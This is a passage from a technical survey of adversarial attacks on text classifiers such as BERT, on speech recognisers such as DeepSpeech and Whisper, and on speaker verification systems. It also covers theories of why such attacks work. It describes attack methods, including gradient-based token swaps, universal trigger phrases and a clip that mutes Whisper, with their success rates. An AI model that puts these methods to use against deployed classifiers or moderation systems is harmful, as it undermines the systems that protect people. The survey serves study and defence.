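Part of the explanation is how such a network handles unfamiliar strings. A word-based classifier treats any misspelling as an unknown word, but a character-based one builds a representation for every string, which can end up near the wrong words. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral". For "pas!t", they were "pasturing" and "pasture".

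Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried adversarial training. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of test items against the undefended model. Training on HotFlip's own swaps reduced this to 69.32%. Training on random character changes barely helped (95.63%), and adding worst-case noise to the embeddings helped only a little more (87.43%), apparently because the noise produces points between characters, which don't prepare the model well for real misspellings. The 69% rate is still high, partly because the training used a faster version of the attack that made all its swaps after a single backward pass, while the test used the full beam search.

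To find out whether people could still understand the altered items, the researchers had crowd workers classify 600 news items, half of them altered. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. The misspellings had little effect on accuracy, but people may still have noticed them, and a spelling checker could undo many of these changes before the text reached the classifier.

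Attacks that swapped whole words were much harder. HotFlip can use the same formula to swap words, but Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and were the same part of speech. They also ruled out changes to very common words such as "the", and swaps between two forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label on 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sarcastic remark that *Enigma* was a good name for such an obtuse film.

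The word-level attack looks far stronger under looser constraints. Xu and colleagues limited the number of words HotFlip could change but describe no restrictions on meaning. Changing one word per film review lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different networks, but the constraints probably account for much of the gap.

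### Searching over probabilities

HotFlip alters a text one swap at a time. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) found a way to run ordinary gradient descent on all the tokens at once. They attacked transformers, the type of network behind BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. The attack uses a matrix $\Theta$ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, which the attack adjusts until texts drawn from them fool the classifier.

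Drawing a token at random is an all-or-nothing choice, which has no useful gradient. Guo and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute, the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Adding this noise to the scores and taking the token with the highest total is equivalent to drawing a token with the softmax probabilities. The formula instead gives every token a weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest total. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.1 gives nearly all the weight to the first.

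The network then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. This average is again a point between words, but that does no harm here because the attack uses such points only during the search and draws real tokens at the end.

The quantity to minimise has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell_{\text{margin}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - \text{BERTScore})\,\big]$$

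The first term is a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's. The second is a fluency penalty, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. The third penalises loss of similarity to the original text, as measured by BERTScore. BERTScore uses contextual embeddings to match each original token with the closest token in the new text, and gives rare words more weight.

The search starts close to the original text. In each row, the entry for the original token starts at 12 or 15 and all the others start at 0. With BERT's vocabulary of roughly 30,500 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 0.84 or 0.99. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack samples up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong. The attack took about 20 seconds per text.

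The table gives the accuracy of three adapted language models before and after the attack, on 1,000 texts from each collection:

| Texts | BERT | GPT-2 | XLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 95.1% → 2.5% | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 97.3% → 4.7% | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.0% → 3.0% | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% |

These results hold after the attack's output is converted back into ordinary text, even though the classifier's software may split that text into different tokens. For example, the attack might produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the software would split the word "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they computed all their accuracies after splitting the text again.

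Their sample texts make the numbers harder to interpret. One news item reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. With the fluency penalty, the attack changed the text so that the "eurozone Union" was negotiating with Barcelona, and the classifier's label changed from World to Business. The new item is readable but absurd, and a person might well still file it under World. Without the penalty, the text contained fragments such as "Thecom" and "accessrage".

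Another sample comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence required pesticide concentrations to stay below official limits where these exist, and the second stated that no limit existed. The attack replaced "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The attack counts as a success even though entailment is arguably the right answer for the new sentence.

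### Universal triggers

The attacks described so far need a new search for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short phrase that would fool a classifier when placed in front of any text. Their search starts from a filler such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of texts, and uses HotFlip's approximation to choose better words. To rule out trivial solutions, they banned words that express sentiment. The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In natural language inference, putting "nobody" before the second sentence made one classifier label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which such words are strong clues to the label, although adding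 "nobody" may also change what the sentence means. Gradients are necessary only for finding a trigger, so anyone can paste it into a text afterwards.

### The dispute over preserved meaning

Most of the criticism concerns attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, using the classifier's scores but not its gradients. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced the best known of these, TextFooler. In that paper's own check, human labels for the altered texts matched those for the originals 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on inference pairs.

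Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that earlier studies had worded the question badly, because people tend to call two long texts "similar" if only a few words differ. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of another synonym attack 2.70. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

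They then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was intact, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The remaining examples were better. For instance, changing "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack changed BERT's classification from negative to positive.

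*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives a still harsher estimate: 96% to 99% of successful attacks by the four methods it studied do not preserve meaning. This estimate is calculated from people's ratings of individual word swaps. For 24% of TextFooler's swaps, people at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved in context. If an attack is valid only when every swap is, and swaps are independent, then 24% of attacks with one swap are valid, about 6% of those with two, and just over 1% of those with three.

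This standard is severe. An altered text only has to keep the class a person would choose, and a clumsy synonym can damage a sentence without turning a bad review into a good one. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this more directly with 378 participants, nine word-swapping attacks and short reviews. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. By the usual definition, about 28% of the supposed successes therefore fail, but participants also disagreed with the official label on about 11% of the unaltered texts.

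The average combines very different results for different attacks. Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts as intended, which is not significantly worse than for real reviews. For BAE, which uses BERT itself to suggest replacement words, the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. A high success rate for BAE therefore means much less than the same rate for TextFooler. Readability was a more general problem, as participants suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the real ones.

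It is unclear how far this applies to the gradient attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because it did not work with the newer models. Xu and colleagues included its word-level version in their human ratings and judged it one of the better methods, but found that every method they had people rate sometimes actually reversed the sentiment of the review. For Guo and colleagues' attack, the evidence is a similarity score between the original and altered texts, which averaged 0.82 for BERT on AG News. Morris and colleagues had to require 0.98 on a similar score before people agreed that the meaning was the same. If the two scores are comparable, many of Guo and colleagues' texts would fall below that threshold, though some of these would still keep their label.

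Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, also used the Gumbel-softmax, but to adjust a language model that rewrites the text. They wrote that the results had meanings similar to the originals, but in one of their examples "flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy", which turns criticism into mostly praise.

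Other researchers responded by looking for better attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked people to fool a classifier by hand. They produced many examples that preserved the meaning, so the classifier's weakness is evidently not just an artefact of careless attack software. The handmade examples were no more natural than those of the best algorithms. *AdvExpander* (2020) describes an attack that adds text instead of replacing words. People classified its examples almost as accurately as the originals, whereas their accuracy on TextFooler's examples dropped to 71.5% for one collection of question pairs.

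In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) made triggers more readable by using gradients to steer a text generator towards phrases that resemble English. One eight-word trigger lowered accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. Raters judged 44% of the texts with these triggers natural, compared with 23% for the older kind and 83% for real text.

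Whether awkward wording matters depends on who reads the text. A phishing email has to convince its recipient as well as the filter, so awkward wording undermines the attack. Morris and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which someone alters a pirated document to get it past a filter, and the people downloading it know about the alteration and do not care. Style would also hardly matter in a form that only software reads, though the text would have to remain true enough to survive a later audit.

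### Newer tests

Checks on meaning are now an accepted part of testing. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists meaning, fluency and the validity of the change as things to check alongside the label. Researchers often leave these checks to software. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five sentiment classifiers for Bangla text, which can be used to moderate content and sort user feedback. Even after adversarial training, BAE changed 54.2% of the correct answers, TextFooler changed 32.1%, and an attack that paraphrased whole sentences changed 15.3%. The researchers enforced similarity with an automatic score and acknowledge that no human annotators checked the results. Since BAE did badly with human readers in English, its 54.2% is probably inflated.

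Study-design classifiers label biomedical papers as, for example, randomised trials or case reports, and these labels can determine which papers reach someone reviewing the evidence for a treatment. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested one such classifier against heavy rewording. After adversarial training, the attack success rate was still 25.31%. It fell to 19.94% when training also masked parts of the text. With that training, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false labels on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.067 under attack. Neither this test nor the one on Bangla used the classifier's gradients to search for changes, so an attacker who had the weights might do better than these figures suggest.

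## Experiments with full access: speech and audio classifiers

A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. An attacker can move any of them slightly up or down, as with pixels, so attacks on sound avoid the main problem with attacking text. The difficulty is that a speech recogniser makes a long series of small classifications, while an image classifier gives one label per picture. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to steer the whole series at once.

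### From waveform to text

Most recognisers first turn the waveform into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short stretch of time, or frame. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, uses a variant with 50 frames per second. For each frame, its network outputs probabilities for the letters a to z, the space and a "blank" symbol. To produce text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, "a a b – – b" becomes "abb".

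Many frame sequences give the same text, so the probability of a text $t$ is the sum over all the sequences $\pi$ that reduce to it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln \sum_{\pi \to t}\; \prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

CTC stands for connectionist temporal classification. In an example with two frames, the first has probabilities of 0.6 for "a", 0.1 for "b" and 0.3 for the blank, and the second has 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Three sequences reduce to the text "a": "a a", "a –" and "– a", where the dash is the blank. Their probabilities are 0.12, 0.42 and 0.06, which total 0.60 and give a CTC loss of 0.51. The text "b" has a probability of 0.11 and a loss of 2.21. An attacker who wants "b" lowers the loss for "b", using the gradient to determine how much to change each frame.

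The attacker needs the gradient for the waveform, because not every altered spectrogram corresponds to a real sound. Cutting the sound into windows, applying the Fourier transform and taking logarithms all have derivatives, so backpropagation can simply continue past the network's input:

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \nabla_s L$$

Here $s$ is the spectrogram, and $J$ holds the rate at which each of its entries changes with each sample of the waveform $x$.

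Unlike a CTC recogniser, Whisper, OpenAI's family of recognisers, generates its transcript one token at a time, choosing each token from the audio and the tokens it has already written, until it produces an end-of-text marker. *TransferBreaker* (2026) illustrates how the two designs fail differently. An attack on a CTC recogniser mostly produces local errors, such as broken words, while an attack on Whisper can make it produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one case, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by a thank-you for watching, with nothing in the transcript to suggest an error.

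The usual measure of damage is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Added words can push the rate above 100%. If someone says four words and the recogniser outputs six unrelated ones, the rate is 150%.

### Choosing the transcript: DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, adapted their image attack to DeepSpeech. They minimised

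$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}(\delta) - \text{dB}(x) \le \tau$$

where $t$ is the text the attacker wants. Decibels measure loudness on a logarithmic scale, and here $\text{dB}(x)$ is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest sample. If the loudest sample of the speech is 10,000 and that of the perturbation is 280, the distortion is 20 × log(0.028), or −31 dB. More negative means quieter. Whenever the search succeeds, the attack lowers the limit $\tau$ and continues until it can find no quieter solution.

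The test used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, each with ten randomly chosen wrong transcripts as targets. The attack produced the exact target text every time, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Most perturbations fell between −15 and −45 dB. Each additional character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Generating a single example took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes per example when the card processed ten at a time.

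The CTC loss is slightly inefficient for the attacker. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", minimising the loss still makes the "A" more A-like, although only the "X" needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the frame sequence found by the first attack and applied the margin loss from their image attack to each frame. They also gave each frame its own constant $c$, since some characters are harder to produce than others. This reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, but the attack worked reliably only when the recogniser picked the most likely symbol in each frame. With the more thorough beam search, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it.

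Some attacks needed much quieter perturbations than others. Making speech transcribe as silence took a perturbation of less than −45 dB. Making five-second clips of classical music transcribe as sentences took −20 dB, and filling all 50 frames per second with a character took −18 dB.

FGSM could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase but could not make it output a phrase the attacker chose. Moving the audio along the FGSM direction lowered the loss at first, but the loss then levelled off far too high for a targeted attack, because the spectrogram computation and the recurrent network make it highly nonlinear. Untargeted success is also less useful in speech than in images. As Carlini and Wagner point out, changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" does little for an attacker.

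Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary speech stopped the perturbations from working. Including the noise in the search fixed this but made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. To survive MP3 compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

### Hiding the perturbation from the ear

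A limit on the perturbation's largest sample is the same throughout a recording, but added noise is easier to hear at some moments than others. Hiss that is inaudible under a loud vowel can be obvious in the pause after it. A loud tone also hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to decide what to discard. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used hearing thresholds based on these effects to place an attack where listeners would notice it least.

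Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned masking into a penalty. For each window of the recording, they found the loud peaks in the spectrum, calculated how far each peak raises the threshold of hearing around it, and combined these into one threshold $\theta(k)$ for every frequency $k$. The penalty is the average excess over that threshold,

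$$L_\theta = \text{mean}_k\, \max\big(P_\delta(k) - \theta(k),\, 0\big)$$

where $P_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 40, 55 and 30 dB and the perturbation's levels are 35, 50 and 38 dB. Only the third counts, with an excess of 8 dB, although the perturbation is loudest at the second.

Minimising this penalty from the start did not work well, so the attack has two stages. It first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner did. It then drops the limit on how much each audio sample can change and reduces the penalty, giving the penalty more weight while the attack succeeds and less when it fails. The attacked system was Lingvo, a recogniser that, like Whisper, produces its output step by step. All 1,000 altered recordings produced exactly the chosen sentence, while Lingvo transcribed only 58.6%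 of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online for the listening tests and excluded three who failed control questions. Each participant wore headphones, did 20 comparisons of one type, and could replay clips as often as they liked.

| Listeners' response | Unaltered | With masking | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
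| Chose the original as more natural than the altered clip | – | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Random guessing would give 50% in the second row. The first row is closest to a real attack, because a victim has no original to compare with. In that row, the difference between the unaltered and masked clips was not statistically significant. When people could compare a clip with the original, they could often hear that something had changed.

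Perturbation budgets for images work poorly for audio. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) allowed each sample to change by 8/255 of the maximum amplitude, the same fraction as the common budget for photographs, and added a masking penalty. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality of the results at 3.01 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or street and say they aimed to keep the audio usable rather than make the change inaudible.

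### One clip for any recording

The attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo need a new search for every recording. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, instead looked for a single clip that would make Whisper transcribe nothing when placed before any speech, much like the universal triggers for text classifiers. The clip lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and its amplitude never exceeds 2% of the maximum. Across a set of training recordings, gradient steps adjust the clip to maximise the probability that Whisper's first output token is the end-of-text marker.

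Raina and colleagues trained a separate clip for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on 2,939 new recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The clips produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings, and the average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even those transcripts lost at least some of their words.

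The clips also worked on other kinds of speech, muting at least 92% of TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short volunteer recordings. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating into English. The success rate was above 94% for the smallest model, but only 10.5% to 50.7% for the medium one, depending on the language. A clip trained on one Whisper model is unlikely to mute another unless its training included both.

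Muting a recogniser could let abusive speech through an automatic moderation system, or protect a private conversation from mass transcription. The attacker does not need to find a new perturbation in either case, so the clip is practical for live speech. It is less certain how suspicious the clip sounds, because Raina and colleagues inferred from its spectrum that it resembles static but did not test it with listeners.

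Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that the clip can be quieter and shorter. On two small English-only models, an amplitude limit of 0.5% and a length of 0.4 seconds preserved most of the effect. They then tried partial suppression, which rewards the end marker at any of the first several positions, not just the first. With an amplitude limit of 0.5% and a length of 0.64 seconds, this raised the share of empty transcripts from 80.4% to 97.9% on the tiny model. On the small model, the share fell from 94.8% to 22.5%, although the word error rate was still 66.5%, compared with about 34% without an attack. Wong and Shen say training for the small model did not converge, so the evidence for partial suppression comes largely from one model. They also ran most experiments only once and used no human listeners.

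### Learned features and live speech

Some newer attacks aim only to make the transcript wrong, rather than to produce a particular one. Zhang and colleagues use no transcript in their loss. They push the internal features of the altered speech away from those of the original in several speech encoders at once, including HuBERT and Whisper's encoder. On one English collection, the word error rate rose from 2.1% to 111% for Whisper and from 2.7% to 157% for HuBERT. Random noise of similar loudness left both below 4%. On seven recognisers not used in the search, the rates under attack ranged from 20% to 64%.

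Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, search among the features themselves. A frozen encoder $E$ called WavLM turns the speech into features that describe its sounds, the attack changes these by at most 10% of their overall size, and a frozen vocoder $V$, a network that generates speech from features, turns them back into audio:

$$x' = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big)$$

The gradient runs back through Whisper and the vocoder to $\delta$. Fifty steps of this feature attack, or about ten seconds of computing, raised the word error rate of Whisper-small on LibriSpeech from 4.75% to 75.43%. Ordinary PGD on the waveform reached 61.06%. The gap was much larger on an adversarially trained Whisper-small, where PGD reached 8.69% and the feature attack 71.26%. The two attacks do not share a perturbation budget, because rebuilding speech through a vocoder can change many waveform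 samples considerably without changing how the speech sounds.

The listening evidence is fairly good for an attack with so large an effect. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips indistinguishable, and found no marked distortion in 92% of the altered clips heard alone. When they transcribed what they heard, their word error rate was 5.47%.

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech has to produce the noise before hearing the words it will cover. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts those words. It records and transcribes the first one to four seconds of an utterance, then uses the language model Llama 3 to predict a likely continuation. A generator trained with gradients from the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 then uses the recorded audio and the text to produce three seconds of noise with 1% of the speech's energy.

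In the best case, which assumes no delay between listening and attacking, the word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63%, compared with 15.15% for the same generator without text. The system actually needs 0.6 seconds on average. With delays of half a second or a second, the rates average about 18% with text and 16% without. It is also unclear whether the forecast itself helps. Replacing it with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words gave only 23.53% in the best-case setting, so accurate prediction cannot fully explain the result. Xie and colleagues did not test the noise with listeners or through a loudspeaker.

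### Recognising the speaker

A speaker verification system, such as one that checks callers to a bank, has a simpler task than a speech recogniser. It turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, computes its similarity to the customer's stored list, and accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The attacker only needs to raise this one score above the threshold. In a typical design, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) applies PGD directly to the similarity score, using four neural networks and 11,338 pairs of recordings from 5,669 speakers. In *AdvSV* (2023), a related collection of attacks, PGD succeeded on all or nearly all attempts when the attacker had full access to the target network.

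*Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) reports results for two older statistical systems, whose scores also have gradients. The attack raised the share of impostors accepted from 7.20% to 96.87% on the first system and from 10.24% to 99.99% on the second. When the perturbation was five times as large, the first system accepted only 18.14%, so the attack had overshot, as FGSM can on images. In an ABX test, where listeners decide which of two clips matches a third, they were right 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Human mimicry is a much weaker threat. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites an experiment in which professional impersonators raised false acceptances only from 9.03% to 11.61%.

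Many verification systems add a second classifier that separates live voices from synthetic or replayed ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019) tested three of these classifiers and measured their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. At the largest budget, FGSM brought all three close to 50%, while PGD pushed them above 85%, so under PGD they mostly labelled fake voices as real and real ones as fake.

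Gradient-based attack methods can also help explain the output of medical sound classifiers. *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis* (2022) applies an iterative version of FGSM to a lung sound classifier to pick out typical and atypical recordings that help explain its answers to doctors.

### Rooms and microphones

An attacker who can upload a file controls every sample the recogniser receives, but loses that control when playing the sound in a room. Small loudspeakers and microphones lose some of the highest and lowest frequencies, walls return delayed copies of the sound, and the recogniser may start its frames at a slightly different moment. Acousticians describe the echoes with a room impulse response $r$, the sound a microphone would pick up from a single sharp click. The microphone receives the convolution $x' * r$, a sum of delayed and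 weakened copies of $x'$.

The standard remedy is to average the loss over many simulated rooms during the search, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on any one of them. Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms for the search and another 100 for testing. Up to 65% of the resulting examples produced the target sentence, or about 50% if the attack also used masking, whereas neither their masked examples nor Carlini and Wagner's ever did so without the averaging. The averaging also made the perturbations easier to hear. Even with masking, listeners heard noise in 83% of these examples, compared with 6% of the unaltered recordings in the same test. Attacks on image classifiers involve a similar trade-off. According to Qin and colleagues, those that survive being photographed need more than 16 times the distortion of purely digital ones.

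Qin and colleagues' attacks worked in simulated rooms but did not fully carry over to real ones. *Imperio* (2019) describes attacks that worked in real rooms, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. They targeted a hybrid recogniser, which combines a neural network with an older statistical model. The attacks were more robust when built using simulated rooms than when built using impulse responses measured on site, so an attacker would not need to visit the room first. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) used a neural network to generate new impulse responses during the search and included masking in the same step. Most earlier methods had added masking afterwards.

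Making a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence can still take considerable effort, as a small recent test shows. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised a recording for more than 700 simulated rooms, played it ten times through a portable loudspeaker, and recorded it with a laptop. The best version took 11.5 hours to compute and produced the exact target text in four of the ten playbacks. Versions made without room simulation never succeeded. Masking made the attack work better, although it should have made the perturbation quieter. This is probably because the masked version went through far more rounds of optimisation, since the version without masking took only an hour. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise.

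Causing errors of any kind is easier than causing a specific one. Liao and colleagues played 100 altered utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played and recorded the same way. The test covered three speakers, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed, so it did not measure how well the attack would work across a noisy room.

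## Explanations of why small changes work, and how they were tested

Small perturbations fool networks that classify images, text and audio, and they also fool linear classifiers, so a good explanation can't depend on the quirks of one design. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* presents evidence against an early idea, recounted in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary inputs as the rational numbers are among the reals. Under that idea, random sampling would almost never hit a pocket, yet one would always be nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's scores on the way. The wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, so the direction of the change evidently mattered much more than the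 exact point it reached.

### Many small changes that add up

Their own explanation starts from a linear score, $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $w^\top \delta$. Suppose there are $n$ inputs, all the weights have the same size $m$, and each input moves by $\varepsilon$. If the signs of the moves are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by

$$\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n}.$$

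If every move has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels, and the score moves by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

The aligned perturbation is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective. The factor is 28 for a digit with 784 pixels and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image with 150,528 values. If changing one value in the colour image by one brightness level shifts the score by 0.0001, changing every value by one level shifts it by about 0.04 when the changes are random and by 15 when they are aligned. Real weights differ in size, which lowers the factor somewhat, to about 310 for the colour image if the weights follow a bell curve.

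This accounts well for the weakness of random noise and for why training on noise is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random changes of size ε to the training digits, FGSM still produced error rates of 86% to 90%, about the same as without the noise.

This argument is incomplete because it compares an aligned perturbation with a random one, and a real image isn't random with respect to the weights. In a larger picture, the evidence for the right class adds up over more pixels, just as the perturbation does. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, separated the two effects by replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width of the picture doubles the $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier. The $L_2$ size of the picture also doubles, so the perturbation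 needed is the same relative to the picture. Ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling. More inputs give ordinary training more ways to produce a vulnerable network, but they don't make a robust classifier impossible.

Researchers also dispute whether deep networks are linear enough for the argument to apply. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its FGSM version share a region. The two lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the linear account. A looser version remains possible, because the small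 effects can still add up if the slope changes only a little at each border. The success of PGD where FGSM fails is consistent with a slope that is useful but keeps changing.

If linearity fully explained adversarial examples, more curved models should resist them better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored template. It still misclassified 55.4% of digits altered with FGSM, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise poorly, however. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the nonlinear function inside adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy rose until the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell beyond that. Because the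 networks had adversarial training, this is only a loose test of the linear account, but it does not support the idea that more nonlinearity is always safer.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Another line of work studies the space of inputs rather than how a classifier computes its answer. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task simple enough to analyse completely. The classifier has to decide which of two spheres a point in 500 dimensions lies on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points classified 20 million new ones without a mistake. PGD, restricted to the inner sphere so that the right answer couldn't change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random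 points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this task. If the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the limit is 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Even if the errors all sit in one compact cap around the pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator.

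Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images, which are points in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1. It has two assumptions. The classifier must assign the class in question to at most half of the cube, and the images of that class must not crowd together too tightly. The number $U$ measures the crowding: it is the highest density of the class, with 1 for images spread evenly over the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or has a differently labelled neighbour within an $L_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

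$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is above 99.9%. In a 224 by 224 colour image, an $L_2$ distance of 1 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.7 brightness levels per value.

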